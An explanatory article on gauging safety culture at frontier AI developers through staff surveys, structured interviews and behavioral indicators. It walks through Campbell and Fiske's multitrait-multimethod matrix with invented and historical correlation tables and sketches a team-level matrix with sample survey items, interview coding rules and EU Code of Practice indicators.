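# Surveys, interviews and behavioral indicators of AI lab safety culture: testing their agreement with the multitrait-multimethod matrix

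## What is safety culture at an AI developer, and why measure it in three ways?

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety. Nuclear experts coined the term, which spread to aviation, railroads, hospitals and offshore oil and is now used in debates about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Researchers can judge such a company's safety culture by surveying its staff, interviewing them, or looking at what the company does. Each method has known faults, so it makes sense to use several and check whether they agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a table of correlations for testing how strong such agreement is as evidence.

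The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a summary report on the Chernobyl accident without defining it. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and in individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The panel admitted that such attitudes are intangible, but said that they leave tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test what lies underneath. It expected everyone in the industry to respond to a general description of good safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it gave specific signs, such as whether staff follow a procedure even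 when they know a quicker way, and how many work orders are pending.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say, at a given time, about how their workplace treats safety. An early definition by the researcher Dov Zohar, quoted in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, is "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments" ("molar" means roughly "taken as a whole"). Many people use culture and climate interchangeably, but the difference matters for measurement. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, which describes a survey for hospital staff, uses the word climate because questionnaires capture perceptions and generally cannot capture behavior, values or competence. Questionnaires also miss the part of a culture that consists of beliefs so familiar that the people who hold them would struggle to put them into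 words.

### Frontier developers, seen from outside

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also uses the term, and sets a threshold of computing power that few companies reach. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer carries out in training a model.

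People outside AI companies have two reasons to care about the companies' safety culture. First, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that because the technology is not highly reliable and nobody understands it well, more depends on whether leaders mean what they say about safety and whether staff can discuss risks without fear of retribution. Second, the companies make the important decisions internally, such as how long to test a model, whether a worrying result counts, and whether to hold back a release. Outsiders see the released model and the documents that come with it. The California law does not change this much. Analysts for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Outside graders, such as the Future of Life Institute with its AI Safety Index, also depend heavily on what companies publish or agree to tell them.

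Published policies are poor evidence of a company's safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on sociotechnical disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. It argues that culture shapes which safety actions people find available, intelligible and legitimate. For example, a company may have a written rule that protects whistleblowers, but whether an engineer there would regard using it as normal depends on the culture.

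### Three methods

In a survey, many people choose from fixed answers to the same short questions, and the assessor averages the results. Surveys are cheap, can be anonymous, and allow comparisons between teams or years. For example, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study of AI workers who keep quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear for their reputations. That would be hard to learn from a company's published policies. The best-known weakness of surveys is that staff choose whether to answer and how frankly.

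Specialists at the IAEA warned in a later manual on assessing safety culture that response rates under 70% can undermine a survey's validity. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its aviation safety office. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), which drew on press accounts of the leaked results, only about a quarter responded, and nearly half of those disagreed that the agency bases safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. The share of the whole office that disagreed could therefore be anywhere from about one in eight, if none of the nonrespondents did, to about seven in eight, if all of them did.

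The subject of a survey's questions also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI at 50% for risk culture and counted in its favor a plan to survey employees. But the planned survey asks for employees' forecasts of AI developments, such as capability gains and benchmark results, so it would reveal little about how they think the company handles danger.

A structured interview yields fewer but longer answers than a survey. The interviewer asks each person the same questions, can request an example, and can check that the person understood. An assessor then codes the answers by placing them on a scale according to written rules. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) held structured interviews with railroad workers for its *CSX Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2025). For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors judge whether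 a developer's culture leads people to actively look for hidden faults before they cause incidents, and not just whether safety policies exist. An auditor could hardly judge this without talking to people, and might ask engineers to describe the last time a colleague looked for a fault that nobody had reported. Interviews are not anonymous, so people may guard what they say. Employers can make this worse. In April 2024, the FRA suspended its assessment of another railroad, Union Pacific, over what it called management interference.

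The remaining method uses behavioral indicators, which are measures that an assessor takes from conduct or records without asking for anyone's opinion. Examples include the share of safety concerns that got a reply within a month and the number of launches that managers postponed. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), a radio station's news item, mentions a real case in which OpenAI delayed the release of a model over safety concerns. The standard worry about indicators is that the same act can have different motives. A company may delay a launch out of caution, or it may delay because the product was not ready and claim caution because that sounds better. Written records have a related problem, since a company may have produced them mainly to satisfy outsiders.

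The same news item also reports that David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, had published an essay criticizing the company's culture and calling for measures similar to nuclear standards. His criticism seems to conflict with the company's conduct in this case. Perhaps both are accurate, and a company with a poor culture sometimes makes a careful decision, but two isolated facts are not enough to tell.

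Ethnography, in which an observer spends a long time among the staff, gives the deepest view of a culture according to the National Academies, but it is slow, expensive and hard to replicate, which makes it a bad tool for comparing companies. The usual advice in hazardous industries is to combine several methods, mostly because one may catch what another misses. Confirmation is a different aim, in which two methods measure the same thing and the assessor checks whether they agree. The IAEA specialists advise against turning interview findings into numbers at all, because they think the value of the interviews gets lost, and they compare methods only at the level of themes and conclusions. This seems right for an organization trying to understand itself. But an outsider who wants to know whether one developer takes safety more seriously than another needs a common scale, and has to accept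 some of that loss to get it.

### Why accidents cannot serve as the check

The obvious way to test a measure of safety culture would be to see whether its scores predict which developers later have accidents. Psychologists call such an outcome a criterion. For example, an employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks identifies good workers by giving it to applicants and correlating the scores of those hired with how well they later do the job.

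Catastrophes at frontier developers are too rare to be a useful test of safety culture. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that five developers have a weak culture and a 1.5% risk of catastrophe each year, while five others have a strong culture and a 0.5% risk. Regulators would want to know about this threefold difference. Yet the ten companies together would produce only about one catastrophe per decade, with a one in four chance of it striking a company with a strong culture. After ten years, an assessor would have a single data point that could easily be misleading. Waiting for it would also defeat the purpose of measuring safety culture, which is to act before a catastrophe.

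Evidence from other industries can only partly fill the gap. The National Academies committee cited a growing body of research in which safety culture predicts both safe behavior and injuries. But that research concerned personal safety, such as protective equipment and days away from work, and the committee asked for more study of the link to major accidents. The gap is wider for AI developers because their offices injure few people, and the harms that critics fear would mostly fall on people outside the company.

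Another option is to count lesser incidents and near misses, which are more common. But these counts depend on people's willingness to report. The aviation safety office set up a confidential reporting system after its leaked survey, and had received roughly 400 reports by January 2022. If each came from a different person, about 6% of the staff had raised an issue. A high count may mean that there are many problems or that people trust the system enough to use it.

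Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when no available criterion is fully adequate, an investigator has to study how a measure relates to many other things and ask whether the whole pattern fits the quality the measure is supposed to capture. For safety culture at AI developers, that means studying how surveys, interviews and behavioral indicators relate to one another, and using their agreement as the evidence that outcomes would otherwise provide.

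### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. The table below shows scores out of ten for how freely staff raise safety concerns at five invented developers. The scores come from the same survey, run in March and again in April, and from interviewers, whose scores are in the last column.

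| Developer | Survey, March | Survey, April | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every column averages 6. To correlate the two surveys, take each developer's distance from 6 in March and in April, multiply the two distances, and add up the products: 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9. Two identical columns would give 10, so the correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. The same steps for the March survey and the interviews give 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 5, a correlation of 0.5. (The divisor is 10 because all the columns contain the same five numbers in a different order. In general it is the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared distances.)

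The 0.9 describes reliability, which is how closely a measure's results agree when someone repeats it in nearly the same way. Validity is whether the score means what its user takes it to mean. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, if employees answer every survey with their boss's reaction in mind, the survey will produce the same flattering score month after month. Validity also depends on the use. The textbook *Reliability and Validity* (2018) gives the example of an extroversion test with items about loud voices. The test does measure extroversion for someone who uses the word to mean having a loud voice, but it may not identify good telemarketers. Similarly, a survey may accurately measure what staff say but be a poor guide to whether their managers would stop a launch.

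Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between "maximally similar methods", and validity is shown by agreement between "maximally different methods". By that standard the 0.5 is the more interesting number, but how interesting depends on how different the methods are, and surveys and interviews both rely on what employees are willing to say. Five companies is also a very small sample. If the March survey is replaced with the April one, in which only A and B have changed places, the correlation with the interviews drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

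The thermometer is a respectable precedent for basing a measure on agreement. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged temperature by touch. The mercury column was taken seriously because its movements roughly matched what people felt, and it later replaced touch as the standard. But the thermometer also had other support. Different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same point, and physicists eventually developed a theory of why mercury expands. Safety culture has no fixed point, like a melting point, to check a measure against. If the survey, the interviews and the records all rank developer E first, E may have the strongest safety culture of the five. It may also be a well-liked employer with tidy files, or the staff, the interviewers and the people who scored the records may all have read the same admiring article. An assessor can't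 tell from agreement alone which explanation is right.

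## How does the matrix tell real agreement from an artifact?

Suppose a developer scores highest on how freely its staff raise safety concerns, both in a staff survey and in interviews. Before believing this result, Campbell and Fiske would want both methods to score a second trait, such as how carefully the company guards its models against theft. If the survey score for raising concerns correlates with the interview score for raising concerns, but correlates just as strongly with the interview score for security, both methods are probably measuring something more general, perhaps how much people like the company. The matrix puts all these correlations in one table.

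### Why it takes two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske call every test or rating scale a "trait-method unit". Some of its features are meant to represent the trait, and others come with the procedure, whatever the trait. For example, people's answers to a survey question about raising concerns depend on its content, but also on its five-point scale and on any tendency they have to agree with everything. Method variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from the procedure, and a score is invalid to the extent that it reflects the procedure.

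Psychologists had suspected this for decades. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike pointed to ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated 0.63 with voice quality. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. But his argument relied on common sense about what the correlation ought to be. Someone could reply that intelligent teachers really do speak better. With only one method, nobody can tell whether two traits correlate highly because they are related or because the same procedure produced both scores.

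Using two methods on a single trait is also not enough. One of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected comes from a study by G. D. Mayo, who had peer ratings and objective measures of intelligence and effort for 166 people. The peer ratings of each trait correlated with its objective measure, at 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. But peer-rated intelligence also correlated 0.46 with the objective measure of effort. If Mayo had studied only intelligence, he would have found a respectable correlation and had no reason to doubt it.

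The two methods should also be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske compare a single measurement to looking into a distorted room with one eye from a fixed point. Rooms of many shapes would produce the same image on the retina. A second viewpoint rules most of them out, but only if it is really different from the first. Two questionnaires have so much in common that their agreement rules out few rival explanations. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise varying the people who supply the observations, the setting and the way of scoring.

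### An invented matrix, region by region

Campbell and Fiske explained how to read a matrix using a made-up example with three traits (A, B and C) and three methods (1, 2 and 3), which gives nine sets of scores. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim gives the example concrete traits and methods. The traits are schoolchildren's self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control (roughly, how much they believe they control what happens to them). The methods are a written test, a teacher's rating and a parent's rating. A1 is then self-esteem measured by the written test, and B2 is self-disclosure rated by the teacher.

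| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
| A3 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.67** | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
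| B3 | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
| C3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are the reliabilities of the nine measures, and form the reliability diagonal.

The monomethod triangle next to each method's reliabilities contains the correlations between different traits measured by that method. For Method 1, these are 0.51, 0.38 and 0.37. If they are high, either the traits are related or the method is pushing all the scores in the same direction.

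The bold numbers form the validity diagonals, one for each pair of methods. Each number is the correlation between two methods' measurements of the same trait, such as 0.57 between the written test of self-esteem and the teacher's rating of it.

A heteromethod ("different-method") triangle lies on each side of each validity diagonal. Each entry in these triangles correlates two measures that share neither trait nor method. For example, the written test of self-esteem correlates 0.22 with the teacher's rating of self-disclosure. These correlations should be the lowest in the table, and they are the baseline for judging the bold ones.

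### The four criteria

The first criterion is that the values on the validity diagonal differ significantly from zero and are large enough to justify looking further. This is convergent validity, the only evidence behind most claims that methods agree. The invented values range from 0.45 to 0.67, so they meet this criterion.

The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. The first is that a validity value should be higher than the heteromethod values in its own row and column. The 0.57 for A1 and A2 is well above the 0.22 and 0.11 in its column and the 0.22 and 0.09 in its row. All nine bold values meet this criterion. Campbell and Fiske admit that it may seem too obvious to state, but they found that published measures often failed it, even when the validity values were substantial.

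A more demanding criterion is that a measure should correlate more highly with measures of the same trait by different methods than with measures of other traits by the same method. A1 meets it, since its validity values of 0.57 and 0.56 exceed the 0.51 and 0.38 in its monomethod triangle. B1 and C1 also meet it, but none of the six measures that use Methods 2 and 3 do. For example, A2 correlates 0.57 with A1 but 0.68 with B2, so a teacher's rating of a child's self-esteem would be more closely related to the same teacher's rating of self-disclosure than to the child's own test of self-esteem. Campbell and Fiske thought this failure was probably typical of research on individual differences.

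The last criterion is that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern in every triangle, whatever the general level of the correlations. The correlation between A and B is the highest in all nine triangles. It is roughly twice as large as the others only in the triangles that pair Method 1 with Method 2 or 3, not in every triangle, as Trochim says. Within Method 2, for instance, A and B correlate at 0.68, and the other two pairs at 0.59 and 0.58. This variation doesn't violate the criterion, which requires only a similar pattern.

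### Reading method variance from the table

Traits A and B correlate 0.51 when Method 1 measures both, and 0.22 when Method 1 measures A and Method 2 measures B. The traits are the same in both cases, so a real relation between them cannot explain the difference. The three measures all have reliabilities close to 0.9, so random error cannot explain much of it either. Campbell and Fiske therefore take the gap of 0.29 as a sign of method variance in A1. The gap is larger for Method 2 (0.68 against the same 0.22), so in Trochim's version the teachers' ratings would be more affected by halo than the written tests.

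The 0.29 is close to the corresponding gaps for A with C (0.27) and B with C (0.26). In these invented numbers, sharing a method therefore adds a roughly fixed amount, which could be subtracted from other correlations measured by the same method. In real data, sharing a method may multiply the correlation instead. Bechger, in *Browne's Composite Direct Product Model for MTMM Correlation Matrices*, describes later work in which Campbell and Edward O'Connell plotted same-method correlations against different-method correlations from actual matrices. The points fell around a line through the origin with a slope greater than 1, as they would if sharing a method multiplied the relation between two traits. With a slope of 1.5, a correlation of 0.10 would rise to 0.15, and one of 0.40 would rise to 0.60.

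Statisticians have not settled whether method effects add up or multiply. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, reports that additive models tend to fit the data better. Either way, the gap is good evidence that method variance is present, but it is harder to say how much of another correlation that variance accounts for.

### Fathers, bosses and peers

L. S. Burwen and Campbell's 1957 study of attitudes to authority is a real example. They measured how 57 people felt about their fathers, bosses and peers, once in an interview and once with a checklist of descriptive traits. The table below again shows reliabilities in parentheses. The study gave none for the interview.

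| | Interview: father | Interview: boss | Interview: peers | Checklist: father | Checklist: boss | Checklist: peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: father | | | | | | |
| Interview: boss | 0.64 | | | | | |
| Interview: peers | 0.65 | 0.76 | | | | |
| Checklist: father | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 | (0.24) | | |
| Checklist: boss | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 | 0.23 | (0.34) | |
| Checklist: peers | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** | 0.21 | 0.45 | (0.55) |

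The interview data give reason to doubt that people carry a general attitude to authority from home to work. If they did, attitudes to fathers and bosses should correlate more highly with each other than either does with attitudes to peers, who are not authority figures. The father-boss correlation of 0.64 is high by the standards of the field, and on its own it would make the theory plausible, but attitudes to bosses correlate even more highly with attitudes to peers, at 0.76.

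For attitude to father, the interview and the checklist correlate at 0.40, higher than any of the four other heteromethod values in the same row and column. For attitude to peers they correlate at 0.23, lower than the 0.27 between peers on the checklist and fathers in the interview. For attitude to boss the correlation is −0.10, so the methods don't agree. Campbell and Fiske conclude that attitude to father shows some validity, attitude to peers less, and attitude to boss none, and that there is no evidence of a general attitude to authority.

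The low reliabilities weaken part of this conclusion. Random error limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else, and the usual ceiling is the square root of its reliability. For fathers on the checklist that ceiling is 0.49, so 0.40 is close to the highest correlation one could expect. If attitudes to fathers and bosses really correlated 0.64, the two correlations between father and boss across methods would be only about 0.31 and 0.37, even with a perfectly reliable interview. The observed values are 0.08 and 0.19, but in a sample of 57 people chance could explain such shortfalls, so the data do not refute the theory, although they fail to support it.

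The result for bosses is more solid. The 95% confidence interval around −0.10 runs from about −0.35 to 0.16, well below the ceiling of 0.58, so the interview and the checklist did not measure the same thing about bosses.

### How common the problem was

Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found were similarly disappointing, because method variance "usually exceeds the amount of trait variance". In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but between 0.10 and 0.16 with a word-association test of the same four traits. In Campbell's own study, military officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership. Only one of the 11 variables had a validity value (0.29) above all the corresponding heteromethod values.

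The problem also arises without questionnaires. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured by activity in a running wheel, which is about as high as the reliability of each measure. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. The wheel evidently measured, in large part, how much a rat tends to run.

Campbell and Fiske used whatever matrices they came across, not a random sample. They did not choose bad examples on purpose, but several of the studies had other aims. They found better results in ratings of trainee clinical psychologists, which they had sought out as a more nearly ideal case. In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)* (1997), Fiske questioned whether published matrices were improving on the "dismaying set" of 1959.

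One exception is a matrix that Kenny reproduces from Mount's 1984 study of managers, in which supervisors, subordinates and the managers themselves rated three skills. The nine validity values average 0.32, and the nine correlations between different skills rated by the same people average 0.26. The raters agreed fairly well on how considerate a manager was (0.35 to 0.49) but poorly on how well the manager gave feedback (0.07 to 0.26). Because a method can work for one trait and fail for another, an assessor has to validate each scale of a survey separately.

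### What to do when the methods overlap

The methods are rarely independent, although we have assumed so far that they are. If two methods share method variance, every correlation between them goes up, including those on the validity diagonal, so the methods appear to agree more than they do.

Campbell and Fiske respond by comparing the validity diagonal with the values around it rather than judging its absolute height. They call this relative validity. In the invented matrix, Methods 2 and 3 illustrate a large overlap. Their validity values average 0.64, against 0.53 for Methods 1 and 2, but their surrounding heteromethod values also average more, at 0.36 against 0.14. The validity diagonal stands 0.27 above its surroundings for Methods 2 and 3 and 0.39 above for Methods 1 and 2, so Methods 1 and 2 provide the better evidence even though they agree less.

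In a study of 125 people by Edgar Borgatta, observers rated how popular and how expansive (roughly, how fond of other people) each person was, first in a group discussion and then in a role play. The ratings from the two situations correlated 0.66 for popularity and 0.76 for expansiveness, which on their own would be excellent validity values. But popularity in one situation also correlated with expansiveness in the other, at 0.58 and 0.66. The same observers had made all the ratings and had rated both traits as part of one task. The average correlation for the same trait, 0.71, was only 0.09 higher than the average for different traits, 0.62.

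The size of the correlations on a validity diagonal can be taken at face value only if the traits are independent of each other and the methods are too. In that case, the correlations in the heteromethod triangles would be zero. Even zeros would not be conclusive, because a negative relation between the traits could cancel out an overlap between the methods. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated in theory. If those traits correlate across methods, the methods probably overlap.

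Relative validity can err in both directions. When the traits are actually related, the comparison removes some of what the assessor wanted to measure. Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, one with verbal and one with pictorial questions. The two forms correlate 0.61 for mechanical knowledge and 0.51 for electrical, but mechanical knowledge on one form also correlates 0.49 and 0.45 with electrical knowledge on the other. The matrix can't be used to determine whether these last two correlations come from genuine knowledge, since people may learn both subjects in a workshop, or from the multiple-choice format of both tests.

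The opposite error occurs when an overlap affects one trait more than the others. This raises a single value on the validity diagonal, leaves the surrounding values unchanged, and looks the same as valid measurement. The four criteria assume that a method influences all traits equally, which Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, list among the hidden assumptions that early critics found.

Despite these problems, Campbell and Fiske consider the comparison with the heteromethod triangles the most generally useful of the four, because what counts as a trait and what counts as a method depends on the investigator's purpose. Their example is R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a test of "social intelligence". Its three subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. The corresponding correlations with subtests of ordinary mental alertness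 averaged 0.33, so the subtests did not show social intelligence to be a separate trait.

But an investigator could also treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the two methods. The values in the validity diagonals and the monomethod triangles then swap places. Comprehension and vocabulary now show some validity, at 0.48 and 0.47, but memory, at 0.31, does not. The heteromethod values stay the same under both arrangements, so they are a more stable basis for comparison than the monomethod triangles, whose meaning depends on which variables are labeled traits and which are labeled methods.

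### Rules of thumb and unequal reliability

The four criteria are rules of thumb. Kenny summarizes the approach as "eyeball the correlations" and complains that it has no standard for a good result. Trochim thinks relying on judgment is a strength, and compares it to a doctor reading an X-ray. But people still need a fixed rule to apply their judgment to, and the rules have changed. Trochim says a validity value should be higher than *all* the values in the monomethod triangles, and none of the nine validity values in the invented matrix meets that rule. Campbell and Fiske compare each measure only with its own correlations, and three of the nine measures pass their test.

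A more serious weakness is that the criteria compare raw correlations, and these depend on reliability as well as on traits and methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two survey scales each have a reliability of 0.90 and two indicators from company records each have a reliability of 0.25. One scale and one indicator measure how freely staff raise concerns, and the others measure how carefully the company guards its models. Suppose also that the two traits truly correlate 0.60, and that there is no method variance anywhere. Random error alone then produces these results:

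- The two survey scales correlate 0.54, which is 0.60 × 0.90.
- The survey and the records correlate 0.47 on the same trait, which is the square root of 0.90 × 0.25.
- The survey and the records correlate 0.28 on different traits, which is 0.60 × 0.47.

An assessor who applied the criteria would compare 0.54 with 0.28 and conclude that the survey has a lot of method variance. The survey scales would also fail the test against their own monomethod triangle, since 0.47 is lower than 0.54. Both findings would be wrong, because noise in the records produces these results. Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one measure might exaggerate the apparent method variance in another, but their criteria do not adjust for it.

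According to Schmitt and Stults, critics soon proposed correcting each correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the example, the 0.54 and the 0.28 both become 0.60, and the apparent method variance disappears. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose a more elaborate version. They use several questions for most traits to estimate what the correlations would be without measurement error, then apply the criteria with formal significance tests. They demonstrate it on data from 18,047 students. Other statisticians prefer models that split each score into trait, method and error. *The Criteria for Convergent and Discriminant Validity in a Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1995) also favors criteria tailored to a specific model, arguing that the original four are generally inadequate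 whether method effects add or multiply.

Correcting correlations for unreliability requires good estimates of reliability, which small studies rarely have. In the study of attitudes to authority, the checklist scores for boss and peers correlate 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.55. The corrected correlation is 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

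## What would a matrix for AI developers contain?

Nobody appears to have published a multitrait-multimethod matrix for an AI developer. An assessor building one would have to choose the traits, write a measure of each trait for each method, and decide whether each row of data describes a company or a team.

### Three traits and nine measures

Other industries have already done much of the work of choosing traits. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that the FAA built for its own staff after Congress required yearly assessments of its aviation safety employees. Its developers took ten traits of a good safety culture from an IAEA model and gathered more than 700 questions from existing surveys. They discarded questions that fit none of the traits, asked experts how well the rest measured the traits, and asked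 staff representatives whether colleagues could understand and answer them, which left 75 questions.

Ten traits are too many for a first matrix. With three methods, they would require 30 measures and produce 435 correlations, while three traits would require nine measures and produce 36. Freedom to raise concerns is an obvious choice, because staff may be the only people who see a fault before a model's release. Priority of safety over schedule matters because developers compete to release first. Learning from incidents matters because a company has to learn from smaller failures to avoid a catastrophe. These traits can also differ within one company, which may let everyone object and still launch on the planned date.

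The table below gives one measure of each trait by each method. The survey items adapt FAA questions, and the rest are illustrations.

| Trait | Survey item (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Interview question and coding rule | Behavioral indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to raise concerns | People on my team can report a safety concern without fear of negative consequences. | "Tell me about the last time someone on your team objected to something on safety grounds. What happened to that person?" 0 = suffered for it; 1 = no penalty, but colleagues or managers discouraged the objection; 2 = no penalty, and the team discussed it openly. | Share of logged safety concerns about the team's work that got a written answer within 30 days |
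| Priority of safety over schedule | My team's leaders put safety before the schedule. | "Tell me about the last time safety work threatened a deadline. What gave way?" 0 = the team skipped the safety work or left it until after the deadline; 1 = the team did a reduced version; 2 = the deadline moved or the product shrank. | Share of the team's releases for which it finished every required safety test before the decision to launch |
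| Learning from incidents | My team uses what it learns from incidents to make its work safer. | "What was the last thing that went wrong here, and what does your team do differently now?" 0 = nothing; 1 = a reminder or a plan; 2 = a specific change already in use. | Share of corrective actions from incident reviews that the team completed by their due dates |

All three survey items ask about the team because the answers will be used to score teams. The FAA's item on learning asks about the whole organization, and its item on production pressure asks about "leaders", which it defines as everyone from supervisors to senior managers. Two people on the same team could answer such questions with different bosses in mind. But the new items reword the FAA's, and Worthington and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects, so the FAA's checks on its questions don't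 carry over. A real survey would average several questions per trait, as the FAA's does with seven on raising concerns and ten on learning.

Interviewers ask about the last real event because a general question ("Is it safe to object here?") would only repeat the survey aloud. If there is no event to describe, the coder should leave the score blank instead of entering 0, since the team may have had nothing to object to.

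The weakest match in the table is between the survey item on raising concerns and the share of concerns that got an answer, because fear of speaking up is different from a slow reply. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) reports that 71.5% of staff in the English health service feel safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8% believe their organization will act on patient safety concerns. The FAA survey offers some precedent for combining the two, since it puts a question about timely feedback under the same trait as questions about fear. Still, a low correlation between this item and this indicator could mean that they measure different things rather than that either method is bad. An assessor with the resources for a fourth trait should separate freedom to speak from response to concerns.

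Staff may also know too little to answer some questions about learning. FAA employees gave neutral or "don't know" answers unusually often to questions about how the agency identifies and resolves problems. Worthington and colleagues suggest that some traits may be easier to assess in other ways, although they also consider whether people were reluctant to answer truthfully.

The three safety traits are probably related, so the matrix should also include an unrelated trait, as Campbell and Fiske advise, such as how promptly a team's expense claims are paid. The FAA's optional questions on job satisfaction would be a poor choice for this trait, because the researchers included them for their known relationship with safety culture.

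### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already includes some indicators of this kind. Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" around systemic risks (the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models) and lists seven examples of indicators.

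Only one is a survey result: anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so, and are familiar with the company's safety framework.

Three are conduct:

- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
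- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The other three describe conditions that could be checked with several methods: leaders set the right tone, people can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking. Interviews would be a natural method, but the measure does not mention them.

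A signatory could use this list to compare a survey with conduct, but mostly for one trait. The survey result and all three conduct indicators concern speaking up or the rules that protect it, so they would provide convergent evidence but almost no discriminant evidence. The survey indicator also combines comfort, awareness and understanding. An assessor should score these separately, because an engineer may know where to report a concern and still dread doing it. Retaliation is the conduct closest to the trait of freedom to raise concerns, but it is a poor indicator for a matrix. If retaliation is rare, nearly every team will score zero, leaving almost no variation to correlate with other measures.

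The code's ninth commitment produces records that an assessor could use to measure learning from incidents. It requires a company to send the authorities an initial report within two days if a model leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. A final report, including an analysis of the root causes, is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The assessor could calculate the share of reports that arrived on time, although meeting deadlines is only weak evidence of learning. The reports also describe the company as a whole.

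### Companies are few, so the unit is the team

The experts who chaired the code's drafting assumed that its systemic-risk obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine. With nine companies, a correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.80, which is too wide to be of much use.

Most existing assessments nevertheless work at the level of the company. The Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator on reporting culture and whistleblowing, which is close to the trait of freedom to raise concerns, but its reviewers give each company a single governance grade based on this and three other indicators. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies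 on 65 criteria based on their written commitments, and it warns that practice may differ. Its scores would therefore be a poor substitute for behavioral indicators.

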